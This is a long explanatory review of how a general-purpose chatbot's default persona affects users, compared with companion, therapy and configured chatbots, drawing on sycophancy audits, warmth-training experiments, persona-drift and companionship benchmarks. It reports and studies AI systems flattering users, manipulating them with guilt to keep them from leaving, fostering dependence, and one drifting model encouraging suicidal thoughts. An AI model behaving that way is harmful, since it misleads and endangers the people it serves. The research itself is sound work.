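# How the default persona of a general-purpose chatbot affects its users, compared with specialised and custom-configured chatbots

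## What a default persona is and what it can be compared with

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational program that its developer offers for any task. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. A chatbot's persona is the manner that stays stable across its conversations, including how chatty it is, how readily it agrees or objects, and whether it claims or denies having feelings. The default persona is the one a user meets when neither the user nor any company between the user and the developer has changed a setting.

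People bring personal problems to general-purpose chatbots as well as practical questions. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) cites a nationally representative survey of more than 1,800 people in which 24% had used language models for mental health needs. The default persona could therefore matter a good deal. Users might grow attached to it, be flattered into bad judgements, or accept wrong advice. Critics raise the same worries about apps that sell friendship or romance, therapy bots, and chatbots whose persona a business or user has set. Whether the default does more or less harm than these depends first on what is being compared.

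### How developers make a default persona

After its first training, a model can imitate almost any speaker, such as a bored clerk or a devoted friend. Developers narrow that range through further training, called post-training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores give 50%, and the chance increases as A's score rises relative to B's. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

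Training on raters' scores can give a chatbot a personality even if nobody asks the raters about personality. If raters slightly prefer reassuring answers, those answers score higher, and training over very many examples can make the chatbot habitually reassuring. Triantoro, in *AIs have ‘personalities’*, notes that raters reward qualities such as warmth, directness and caution, and that raters at different companies shape different characters.

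Developers also write down the character they want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Its defaults include honesty, factuality, personality and style, according to Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026). Anthropic's counterpart is a long description of Claude's intended values and behaviour. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that this text plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. For example, Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude uses the constitution to construct synthetic training examples, which later versions can learn from.

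A specification describes how a model is meant to behave, but the model may not behave that way. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 version of the Model Spec called for a model that acts like a "firm sounding board" and does not simply absorb ideas and give praise. Testing is needed to show whether a particular release does this, and Guo and Wolfe built their evaluation suite for that purpose.

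The last layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. According to Triantoro, xAI instructs its chatbot Grok to be irreverent and minimally restrictive. A company can change a persona quickly by editing the system prompt, without retraining the model. Developers and users can add their own instructions. OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command, with its own first, then those of the developer who builds a service on the model, then those of the user. Most of the Model Spec consists of guidelines that developers and users may override. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its models, and users.

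Because of this layering, studies of the same model can involve different personas, which readers may confuse. The persona in a consumer app includes whatever the company put in its system prompt. A researcher who queries the model through its programming interface, with no system prompt, sees only the persona produced by training. An experimenter who writes prompts to make a "warm" and a "cold" version has built two custom configurations, and neither necessarily resembles the product people use.

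### The personality users perceive

Triantoro separates designed personality, which developers build in through training, instructions and safety settings, from perceived personality, which is what users experience. The two often differ. A chatbot meant to be helpful can come across as flattering, and one meant to be neutral can seem cold. Users will read a character into a chatbot even if the company designs no persona, because any way of answering has some tone. Experiments therefore cannot use a chatbot without a persona as a baseline. Researchers can compare a warm manner with a plain one, but the plain manner also has effects.

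Perceptions also vary from user to user, which makes them hard to use as evidence about design. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) reports that people who perceived more warmth, emotional intelligence, sentience or trustworthiness in an AI system also showed more problematic use of it. This could equally be because warm chatbots encourage such use or because people who already rely on a chatbot come to see it as warm.

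Use can also reshape the persona. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, referred to as Vera, who began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. She found Claude personable. By November 2025 she and a customised Claude named Theodore had declared their love for each other. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait. Vera started with the default and ended with a persona of her own making, and there may have been no single moment when she switched, which makes it hard to draw a boundary between default and custom personas. A single magazine interview cannot show how often this happens. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another scoping review, describes something similar among students using chatbots built on GPT-3,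 an early language model. Some treated the chatbot as a confidant even when it was presented to them as a support tool.

### The chatbots on the other side of the comparison

Companion chatbots contrast most sharply with the default. According to De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, they differ from assistants in that they give empathetic rather than neutral replies, have no particular task to finish, and are designed for long-term bonds. He puts Character.AI at 28 million active users and Replika at 2.5 million. Scholich divides companion chatbots into apps with one central chatbot that adapts to its user over time, such as Replika, and character platforms, where users create characters and publish them for others. A character platform has no single persona to study, so Scholich left such platforms out of the comparison with therapists.

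Therapy and tutoring bots serve one purpose and often follow a set method. An operator-configured deployment is a general model with a business's own system prompt, such as the customer service chat on a shop's website. A user-configured persona comes from custom instructions, a preset, or repeatedly steering the chatbot in one direction over time. The categories overlap. Many therapy bots are general models with an operator's instructions, and Theodore is a romantic companion within a general-purpose product.

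Suppose a woman has shouted at her partner, he has walked out, and she types "Was I wrong?" into each of these. The table sketches how each would typically respond.

| Chatbot | Task | Interface and marketing | Safeguards | Who tends to use it | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, default persona | Anything; the quarrel may follow a question about tax | Plain text box, sold as an assistant | The developer's general rules | Almost anyone | Polite and sympathetic, with a list of suggestions |
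| Companion | Company and affection | A named character with a face, sold as a friend or partner | The app's own rules | People looking for company | Affectionate, on her side |
| Therapy bot | Relief from distress | Sessions and exercises, sold as mental health support | Crisis procedures, referral to people | People who feel unwell | Calm, asks about her thoughts |
| Operator-configured shop assistant | Orders and refunds | Chat window on the shop's site | Instructions to stay on topic | Customers | A kind word, then back to the order |
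| User-configured persona | Whatever she has set up | The same app as the default | The same rules as the default | People who took the trouble to configure it | Whatever she asked for |

If she is more certain that she was right after talking to the companion, the way it talked to her may be one cause. She may also have chosen that app because she wanted someone to take her side, or she may listen more closely to a chatbot with a name and a face.

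In May 2024, Scholich's team ran a real version of this example by sending two scripted sets of messages to seven chatbots. One set concerned a relationship problem between two people and their parents. The other concerned depression and social anxiety, and led to suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists answered the same messages, then read the logs of ChatGPT, Pi (a companion from Inflection AI) and Replika without knowing which was which. On the relationship problem, their rankings showed no statistically significant difference between the three chatbots.

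The chatbots as a group differed from the therapists. On average, therapists asked the user to elaborate 6.6 times and chatbots 3.4 times. Chatbots gave more suggestions (7.4 against 3.0), affirmations (2.3 against 0.8) and reassurances (1.6 against 0.2), and wrote more words (about 1,415 against 393). Because these counts pool the chatbots, they can't be used to compare ChatGPT's default manner with Replika's, and seventeen rankings are too few to establish that the two are equal. The study did test a shipped default, but OpenAI has long since replaced that generation of model.

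### Attachment, sycophancy and over-trust

In most research on chatbots, attachment means an emotional bond with the program, and researchers usually measure it by distress at separation and the wish to return. Emotional dependence is narrower and means that the person needs the chatbot to manage their feelings. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) explains that familiarity and affection can make someone want to come back, whereas dependence concerns how heavily they rely on the chatbot to handle distress and whether they keep control over using it. Hours of use don't show whether someone is attached or dependent, since the same number of hours can go with idle enjoyment or with a central role in someone's emotional life.

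Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating users more than the facts or a fair judgement warrant. It is a behaviour of the model, so researchers can measure it without users, by giving the model cases where most people would find the writer at fault and counting how often it takes the writer's side. Its effect on people has to be measured separately. Triantoro describes a Stanford study that measured both. Eleven leading models affirmed users' actions roughly 50% more often than human responders did, and participants who received overly agreeable advice grew more convinced that they were right. The second result could not have been inferred from the affirmation rate alone, because users might have disregarded the flattery.

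Over-trust means accepting a chatbot's advice when the advice is wrong. It differs from reporting trust on a questionnaire and from following good advice, so measuring it requires cases where the chatbot errs. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School ran experiments with such cases. Triantoro reports that participants followed correct advice about 93% of the time and wrong advice nearly 80% of the time. The gap of about 13 points suggests that they did little to tell the two apart. The figures do not show how much the chatbot's manner contributed to participants' readiness to accept its advice.

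The three outcomes can occur separately. Users may trust a terse, formal chatbot too much because they mistake its flat tone for objectivity. A warm chatbot can still disagree with a user, for example by saying, "I can hear how hurt you are, and I think you owe him an apology." The therapists in Scholich's study named the user's emotions as often as the chatbots did and did not differ significantly from them in expressing sympathy, but affirmed the user about a third as often, which shows that attention to feelings need not bring approval. Attachment does not need flattery either. De Freitas cites an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used manipulative tactics when users tried to leave, including the reproach "I exist solely for you, remember?" He argues that such lines appeal to the wish to look after someone who seems to be in need.

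The three outcomes may still affect one another. Participants in the Stanford study rated the flattering AI as more trustworthy, and users who trust such an AI have less reason to check its claims. A study that measures only one of the outcomes will not detect this interaction.

### Whether the bond counts as attachment

Psychologists use the word "attachment" more strictly than most writers on chatbots do. John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed the strict sense to describe infants and their caregivers, and others later extended it to adults. An attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to and turns to when distressed (the safe haven). The figure also gives the person the confidence to explore the world (the secure base), and the person is distressed when the figure is absent.

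De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four signs. As evidence of closeness, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day, some of whom kept it open while they worked. As evidence of separation distress, he notes that users grieved after updates changed a chatbot's character. For the safe haven, he cites experiments in which a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a human stranger, though he also reports a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer helped more. For the secure base, he cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion felt more connected to their university than students without one, and a survey in which 18% of teenagers said they used AI companions to practise social interaction. He concedes that the evidence for this last sign is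 the most tentative.

A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* reaches a different conclusion, according to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026). Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues examined 12 original studies, ten of them peer-reviewed and two preprints. They found that people form bonds with AI that matter to them, but that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They also object to grouping physical robots, scripted chatbots and generative systems together. The records of their original database search were lost, so they rechecked each source by hand, dropped two and added one. They do not claim that the resulting set is complete, so they could have missed a study that provides the missing evidence.

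Much of the disagreement is about how much evidence is enough. De Freitas draws his four signs from separate studies of different people, but a stricter reader could ask for all four in the same users towards the same chatbot. For example, one of the 12 studies in the review surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app. That support resembles a safe haven, but the finding does not test whether the students also used the app as a secure base.

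De Freitas and Dolan also define attachment differently. De Freitas includes one-sided bonds with celebrities, while Dolan excludes them. The wider definition makes it easier to count bonds with chatbots as attachment.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the dispute. Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio use the theory to study the functions that an AI system can serve for its users, in research that Waseda University announced in 2025. The preprint *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a separate concept, a sustained and emotionally invested bond with a digital entity that responds or seems to. Measurements are also still inconsistent. Of eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, three measured it as an emotional relationship and five used frameworks from addiction research. Rates of "attachment" from two such studies may therefore not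 describe the same thing.

The case is even weaker for the default persona, because most of the evidence comes from companion apps. In one pair of surveys that De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users placed ChatGPT below all their human relationships. But people chose which of the two to use, so we can't tell whether the personas caused the difference.

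### Three causal questions

"Does the default persona harm people?" can mean several things. Let Y(p, r, t) be an outcome, such as how sure the woman is that she was right to shout, measured after she talks to a chatbot. Here p is the chatbot's persona, r is the product's other features, and t is what someone has told her the chatbot is.

- The effect of the persona is Y(warm, r, t) − Y(plain, r, t). Only the manner changes.
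- The effect of the product is Y(p₁, r₁, t₁) − Y(p₀, r₀, t₀), for instance a companion app against a general-purpose chatbot. Everything changes at once.
- The effect of what users are told is Y(p, r, "friend") − Y(p, r, "assistant"). The chatbot stays exactly the same.

The effects of the persona, the product and the description matter for different decisions. A developer choosing a tone needs to know the effect of the persona, a parent deciding whether to allow an app needs the effect of the product, and a regulator writing advertising rules needs the effect of the description. One effect can't be inferred from another. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* points out that some companion apps let users unlock new capacities by coming back more often. That feature could foster dependence under almost any persona. The effects may also depend on one another. For example, a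 warm manner might have little effect in a tax assistant but a large one in an app described as a friend. Comparisons between people who picked their own chatbots, such as the Replika and ChatGPT surveys, don't isolate any of the three effects, because the people also differ.

Knowing that a chatbot wrote a reply can affect how people rate it. Psyche's *Why we're falling out of love with our AI confidants* summarises an experiment in which 556 participants rated written replies from ChatGPT-4, expert crisis responders and people without training. Participants judged the chatbot's replies more compassionate and preferred them. They still preferred them when the researchers revealed which replies came from the chatbot, but less strongly.

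In the other, described in Flash's *Τα chatbots «δένονται» περισσότερο με τους ανθρώπους*, a Greek news report, young adults got to know a stranger by text chat. At first everyone believed the stranger was human, but half were talking to a character played by an AI system. After small talk, both groups felt equally close to their partner. When the questions turned personal, the group talking to the AI felt closer than the other group did, perhaps because the AI character used more words about feelings and private thoughts. The researchers then varied what they told participants about the partner. Participants who believed it was an AI felt less close to it and gave shorter answers, whether or not it really was one.

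The manner and the description therefore had opposite effects. Users of an openly artificial chatbot experience both at once, so a comparison of whole products would measure only their combined effect. Both experiments compared "human" with "AI", whereas the products in the table are all openly AI and differ in whether the seller calls them an assistant, a friend or a therapist. The "therapist" label already worries professionals, and Scholich notes that the American Psychological Association has written to the US Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that present themselves to consumers as therapists.

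## Tests of model behaviour without users

Before studying how a chatbot's manner affects people, researchers can establish what that manner is by sending the model a set of messages and grading its replies. This method doesn't expose participants to bad advice, and one team can test dozens of models. The grader is usually another language model following written instructions, because reading thousands of replies by hand would take too long. The meaning of a score depends on which replies the grader marks down and what the researchers compare them with.

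### How often models take the user's side

The Stanford study described earlier, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), includes an audit of this kind, covering 11 models. Four were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model agreed with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues wanted to detect a broader kind of flattery. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts what the user said but still approves of what the user did.

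The grader checked whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The score is

action endorsement rate = A / (A + N),

where A is the number of replies that explicitly affirm the action and N the number that explicitly do not. Replies that do neither drop out, and most did. On a set of 3,027 requests for advice, the median model had only 885 replies left to count. The rate therefore describes what models do when they take a position, and a model that usually offers a neutral list of suggestions could still score high.

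Cheng and colleagues used three sets of messages, each with its own baseline. The first set was the advice requests, where human replies affirmed the user's action 39% of the time. The second held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team kept only posts where the forum had voted against the writer, which sets the human baseline at 0%. Models affirmed the writer in 51% of these cases. The third set held 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and models affirmed 47% of those on average.

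The main result was that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which seems to be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On the advice requests the gap was 48%, and the chart of those results labels each model's bar with its difference from the 39% human rate. The models' rate would then be about 87%, compared with about 58% if the 48% were a relative increase. Both are well above the human rate.

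The Reddit baseline is strict because it counts only the majority verdict and leaves out the minority who sided with the writer, so an individual commenter would not have scored 0% either. Because the vote went against the writer in every post in the set, the 51% figure doesn't show whether models affirm writers who were in the right more often than those who were in the wrong.

### Whether models are becoming friendlier

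Besides flattery, a persona can include relationship-seeking, or behaviour that invites a social bond. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on this behaviour. Their definition covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user. Each model replied once to each of 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 10 against a written rubric. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year of release date (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

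The scores have no human baseline, so they can't show whether a model is friendlier than a person would be. Kirk and colleagues instead compared the models with an adjustable version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They found a steering vector for relationship-seeking, which is a direction v in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Adding λv to those activations makes the model friendlier when λ is positive and more distant when λ is negative. At λ = 0, the model is unchanged. The median model from 2025 scored about the same as Llama at λ = 0.28. By this measure, typical defaults had become friendlier than Llama's, but they were well short of λ = 1, the friendliest setting in the team's main trials with participants.

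Language models wrote the prompts, some of which request a description of how a model would respond instead of an actual response. The trend is therefore better evidence of a change between model generations than of how ChatGPT treats people in ordinary use. The scores in both audits are also for models, not for consumer apps with their own system prompts.

### What happens when developers add warmth

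Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of warmth by comparing each of five models with a warmer copy of itself, because different models vary in much more than warmth. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations with more empathy and informality, while keeping the content the same. They then trained the five models, GPT-4o and four open-weight ones, on the rewritten replies.

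The warm copies made more mistakes on questions with a checkable answer. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that tempt people into common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, from original error rates between 4% and 35%. The abstract gives a higher figure of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original versions widened to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. In one of the paper's examples, a sad user says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the claim, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

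Any extra training might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites of the same replies, which were concise and emotionally neutral. The cold copies did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm copies also kept most of their general ability, and only the smallest model scored lower on a test of broad knowledge. Shorter replies explained little of the rise in errors, which still averaged 7.0 points after adjusting for length. These controls are strong evidence that the warm style caused the rise, although "cold" and "warm" replies may differ in more than warmth.

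The default in this experiment is the original model, which made fewer errors than its warm copy. This is reassuring about those defaults only in comparison with warmer models. The cold version of one Llama model was more accurate than the original, so the original's default manner may already have reduced its accuracy somewhat.

Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern using their steering vector. Llama's score on a sycophancy test rose steadily from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, even though they had trained the vector to change friendliness, not agreement.

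An operator who cannot retrain a model would more likely write a system prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by giving three of their models the same few sentences of instructions for warmth. When users stated wrong beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another, but the effect was weaker and less consistent than after training.

Users can also change much of a chatbot's default persona with one sentence. Kirk and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o persona prompts, then had a simulated user ask for a different style midway through the conversation, for example "talk to me like we're close friends". The models' relationship-seeking scores changed by 3.9 to 4.5 points on the ten-point scale. Llama without steering changed about as easily, but strongly steered versions changed by less than 0.25 points.

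### Drift away from the default

A persona can also change without anyone asking for it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study by a team that includes Anthropic researchers, measured this inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its activations. They recorded its activations in its normal manner as well. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

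v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation when fully playing other characters).

The projection of a reply's activations onto v measures how close the model is to its default persona. The value is high when the model answers much as its developer trained it to, and falls as it moves towards some other character.

To see when the value falls, the team had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the tested models, which had no system prompt. There were 100 conversations on each of four topics. The tested models stayed near the default when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. All three tested models drifted in this way, whichever of the three other models played the user. The default was therefore least stable when users talked about their feelings,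 which is when they are likely to be most vulnerable.

The wording of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Much of the apparent drift in long conversations may happen because users' later messages are more personal or more probing, rather than because length itself gradually weakens the persona. If so, a personal or probing first message could move a model as far as the same message at turn 12.

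Drift from the default persona is not always harmful. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and then asked it a harmful question. The model gave harmful answers more often the further the role had moved it from its default, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The particular role also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful answers. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

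The team also tested a remedy that they call activation capping. For an activation h and a floor τ, it applies

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis. Suppose v has length 1, the floor is 10 and the position is 6. The formula then adds 4v and brings the position back up to 10. If the position is already 12, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. This supports the idea that the default persona itself keeps some bad behaviour in check, at least in those two models.

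### Tests of companionship behaviour

Some benchmarks test how models respond when users treat them as companions. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) drew on psychological theory and user data to write 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours. Each reply is classed as companionship-reinforcing, boundary-maintaining or neutral. Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 differed markedly, but all gave many more companionship-reinforcing replies than boundary-maintaining ones. Replies are judged against the researchers' view of a suitable boundary, not against a sample of what people say to one another.

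According to *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), the original INTIMA used one judge and one reply per prompt. *Beyond Small Talk* applied INTIMA's measures with three judge models, which gave three different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases. This is weak evidence of agreement, because there were only three possible ratings and the figure excludes cases where two judges outvoted the third.

INTIMA's prompts are single messages, but attachment grows over many. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) cites AnthroBench, a test with five-turn conversations. For 9 of its 14 human-like behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn. The conversations in *CoMPASS*'s own benchmark last up to 12 turns, with a simulated user who pushes harder as they go on. Claude Sonnet 4 plays this user as one of four people, including a recently widowed retired engineer. Depending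 on the condition, the user treats the chatbot as a person, grows attached to it, comes to depend on it, does all three, or, in a control condition, does none of these. A judge scores every reply on seven behaviours, from 0 (keeps a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively reinforces the bond).

Singh and colleagues tested eight models that consumers could use for free in April 2026, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Average scores across all conditions ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok. All the models except the two Claude models scored significantly higher with all three kinds of pressure combined than in the control condition. Gemini 3 Flash's reply to the widower included "you are never 'gone' from my perspective", and Grok 4.1 Fast's reply to a user who was relying on it for decisions included "Yes, come to me first".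 Models from the same company resembled each other more than they resembled models of similar size from other companies, so Singh and colleagues suspect that post-training matters more than size.

Claude Sonnet 4 was also the main judge, so it may have favoured the Claude models, which came out best. No human rated the replies. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, put the eight models in almost the same order. But it rarely gave a 0, and its highest model average was 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times for Claude Sonnet 4. In 24 tests of whether one kind of pressure raised the matching score, the two judges' scores gave different results for statistical significance in 10 and for the direction of the effect in 7. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the size of the differences is uncertain. Even the highest average was close to "neutral", although Gemini 3 Flash and the Grok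 models passed 1.5 by the twelfth turn under combined pressure.

CoMPASS varies the user's behaviour but not the model's instructions, so it can't show whether a companion app's prompt would make a model behave worse than it does by default. INTIMA's main results can't show this either, because they compare different models. Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing each original model with the same model given a warm system prompt. However, they wrote those prompts themselves rather than taking them from a companion app or a business.

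### When models play the users

Simulation can also measure the user's side of the conversation. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had models play both parties in 23,400 conversations. The models date from late 2026 and include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the study is more current than either audit. The assistant was neutral, prosocial or sycophantic. The neutral assistant was told only to be helpful, which makes it the closest to a default. The prosocial one encouraged independence and pointed users to people in their lives, and the sycophantic one went along with the user and put the user's comfort first.

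Yan and colleagues counted how often simulated users' messages treated the assistant as having a mind, for instance by asking "What do you think?". The share of such messages was 1.0 percentage point higher with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one, and the prosocial assistant left it unchanged. The prompts had a larger effect on the assistant's own messages. The share in which it presented itself as having a mind rose by 15.2 points with the sycophantic prompt and fell by 8.6 with the prosocial one.

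The simulated users responded somewhat more to memory. In half of the conditions, the assistant had five facts about the user, supposedly from earlier sessions. This raised the users' share by 3.2 points on average. The increase was 9.2 points when GPT-6.1 Sol played the user and 1.0 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and there was none with OSim-8B, a model trained to imitate people. Users played by Sol often asked how the assistant knew such details, and each question counted as treating it as a knower. Yan and colleagues did not tell the simulated users that the assistant had a memory, whereas many real users know that theirs does.

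The share of user messages that attributed a mind to the assistant depended more on which model played the user than on which model played the assistant. It ranged from 17.8% to 52.9% across user models, but only from 32.2% to 35.4% across assistant models. Describing the user as anxious about attachment raised the share by 24.0 points with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.6 points with Sol. The simulated users are models following a written description, and each model portrays an anxious person differently. Their median message length also varies, from 56 to 183 words, and a longer message has more chances to include a phrase that attributes a mind.

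The small effect of style is therefore only weak evidence that style doesn't matter to people. Yan and colleagues cite a parallel study in which the AI's attributes affected human participants much more than simulated ones. They warn against taking their result to mean that a sycophantic assistant is safe.

A simulated classroom depends even more on its builders' choices. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) simulates 20 students who chat, quarrel and make up according to fixed rules. A stressed student may consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is given one of six style prompts. A second call to the same model sets how much the exchange changes the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI. The students' messages to the chatbot come from three fixed templates, so a model determines their reactions but not their words.

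After 50 simulated days, in all ten classrooms tested, the affirming prompt left students less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than having no chatbot. The simulation's rules contributed to that result, because a student's self-reliance can never fall without a chatbot. Confiding in a friend, making up after a quarrel and keeping a worry to oneself all raise it. The affirming prompt also lowered stress slightly, but that effect reversed when Tamai and Dan scaled down the evaluator's changes. The study compares configured chatbots with no chatbot and does not test Gemini's plain default.

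### From exposure to effect

All of these tests measure model behaviour that users might encounter. They are incomplete even as estimates of exposure, because researchers rather than users choose the prompts. If a model flatters users half the time when they describe a quarrel, someone who describes one every night will encounter far more flattery than someone who asks about spreadsheets.

Researchers still have to measure the effect on readers separately, because it does not necessarily increase with a model's score. When Kirk and colleagues tested their adjustable model with people, participants liked a moderately friendly setting more than the friendliest one.

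## Short experiments on agreement, warmth and trust

In a short experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and question them right afterwards. The groups should start out alike, so a difference between them at the end is probably an effect of the version. This avoids the selection bias that undermines comparisons between people who chose Replika and people who chose ChatGPT. But participants spend only a few minutes with a chatbot they have never used before, usually on a task the researchers picked.

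### Agreement and the feeling of being right

Besides auditing 11 models, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on how sycophancy affects people, with 2,405 participants in the United States. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that readers can check that they did not pick the analysis with the most striking result. Their 2025 preprint covered only two, with 1,604 participants.

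In two experiments described in the preprint, Cheng and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves in a quarrel taken from Reddit. They chose four posts whose writers were in the wrong according to the forum but not according to GPT-4o. Each participant read one post and one reply, which either agreed or disagreed with the writer. The agreeing replies were GPT-4o's own. For the disagreeing replies, the team had GPT-4o rewrite its answers in the same style but with the forum's arguments and verdict. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing something about themselves.

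In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot in an eight-round live chat. The chatbot was GPT-4o, with a system prompt to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. To limit distress, the team asked for fairly minor and ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business.

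The table gives the average rating after agreement minus the average rating after disagreement. The percentages are relative to the disagreeing group.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone also varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, supposed author also varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
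| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

All six differences were statistically significant. Participants' messages to the other person showed a similar pattern, with 75% apologising or admitting fault after a disagreeing reply, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody received the messages.

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own quarrels. Judging from the percentages, the agreeing groups averaged about 5.1 to 5.3 on the seven-point scale in all three experiments. The disagreeing groups varied more, averaging roughly 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2. People may resist criticism of their own conduct more than criticism of a stranger's, or the participants in the live chat may have had better reasons to think they were right.

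Agreement may have these effects partly because an agreeing chatbot rarely brings up the other person's point of view. In the live chats, the agreeing version suggested considering that view in fewer than 10% of its messages, and the disagreeing version did so much more often. This analysis was exploratory, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether mentioning the other person's view would by itself have made participants more willing to apologise.

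Participants also rated the quality of agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they reported 6% to 8% more trust in the agreeing chatbot's competence and 6% to 9% more trust in its integrity, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. They described the agreeing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disagreeing one, so many apparently did not notice the flattery.

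The effects remained after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and they conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. Their samples support this for ordinary American adults in minor conflicts, but did not include people in a crisis or outside the United States.

### Where an unmodified default would fall

The experiments compare agreement with disagreement and include no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Every group received a reply, so the results can't show how much of each difference came from agreement making people surer and how much from disagreement making them less sure.

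The agreeing replies to the four imagined quarrels came from an unmodified GPT-4o, but the team had chosen those posts because GPT-4o sided with the writer. In the audit, the average model sided with the writer in 51% of posts where the forum had not. If the effect were the same for every post, a typical default would make people about one point surer (0.51 × the 2.04 in the table's first row) than a chatbot that always gave the forum's verdict.

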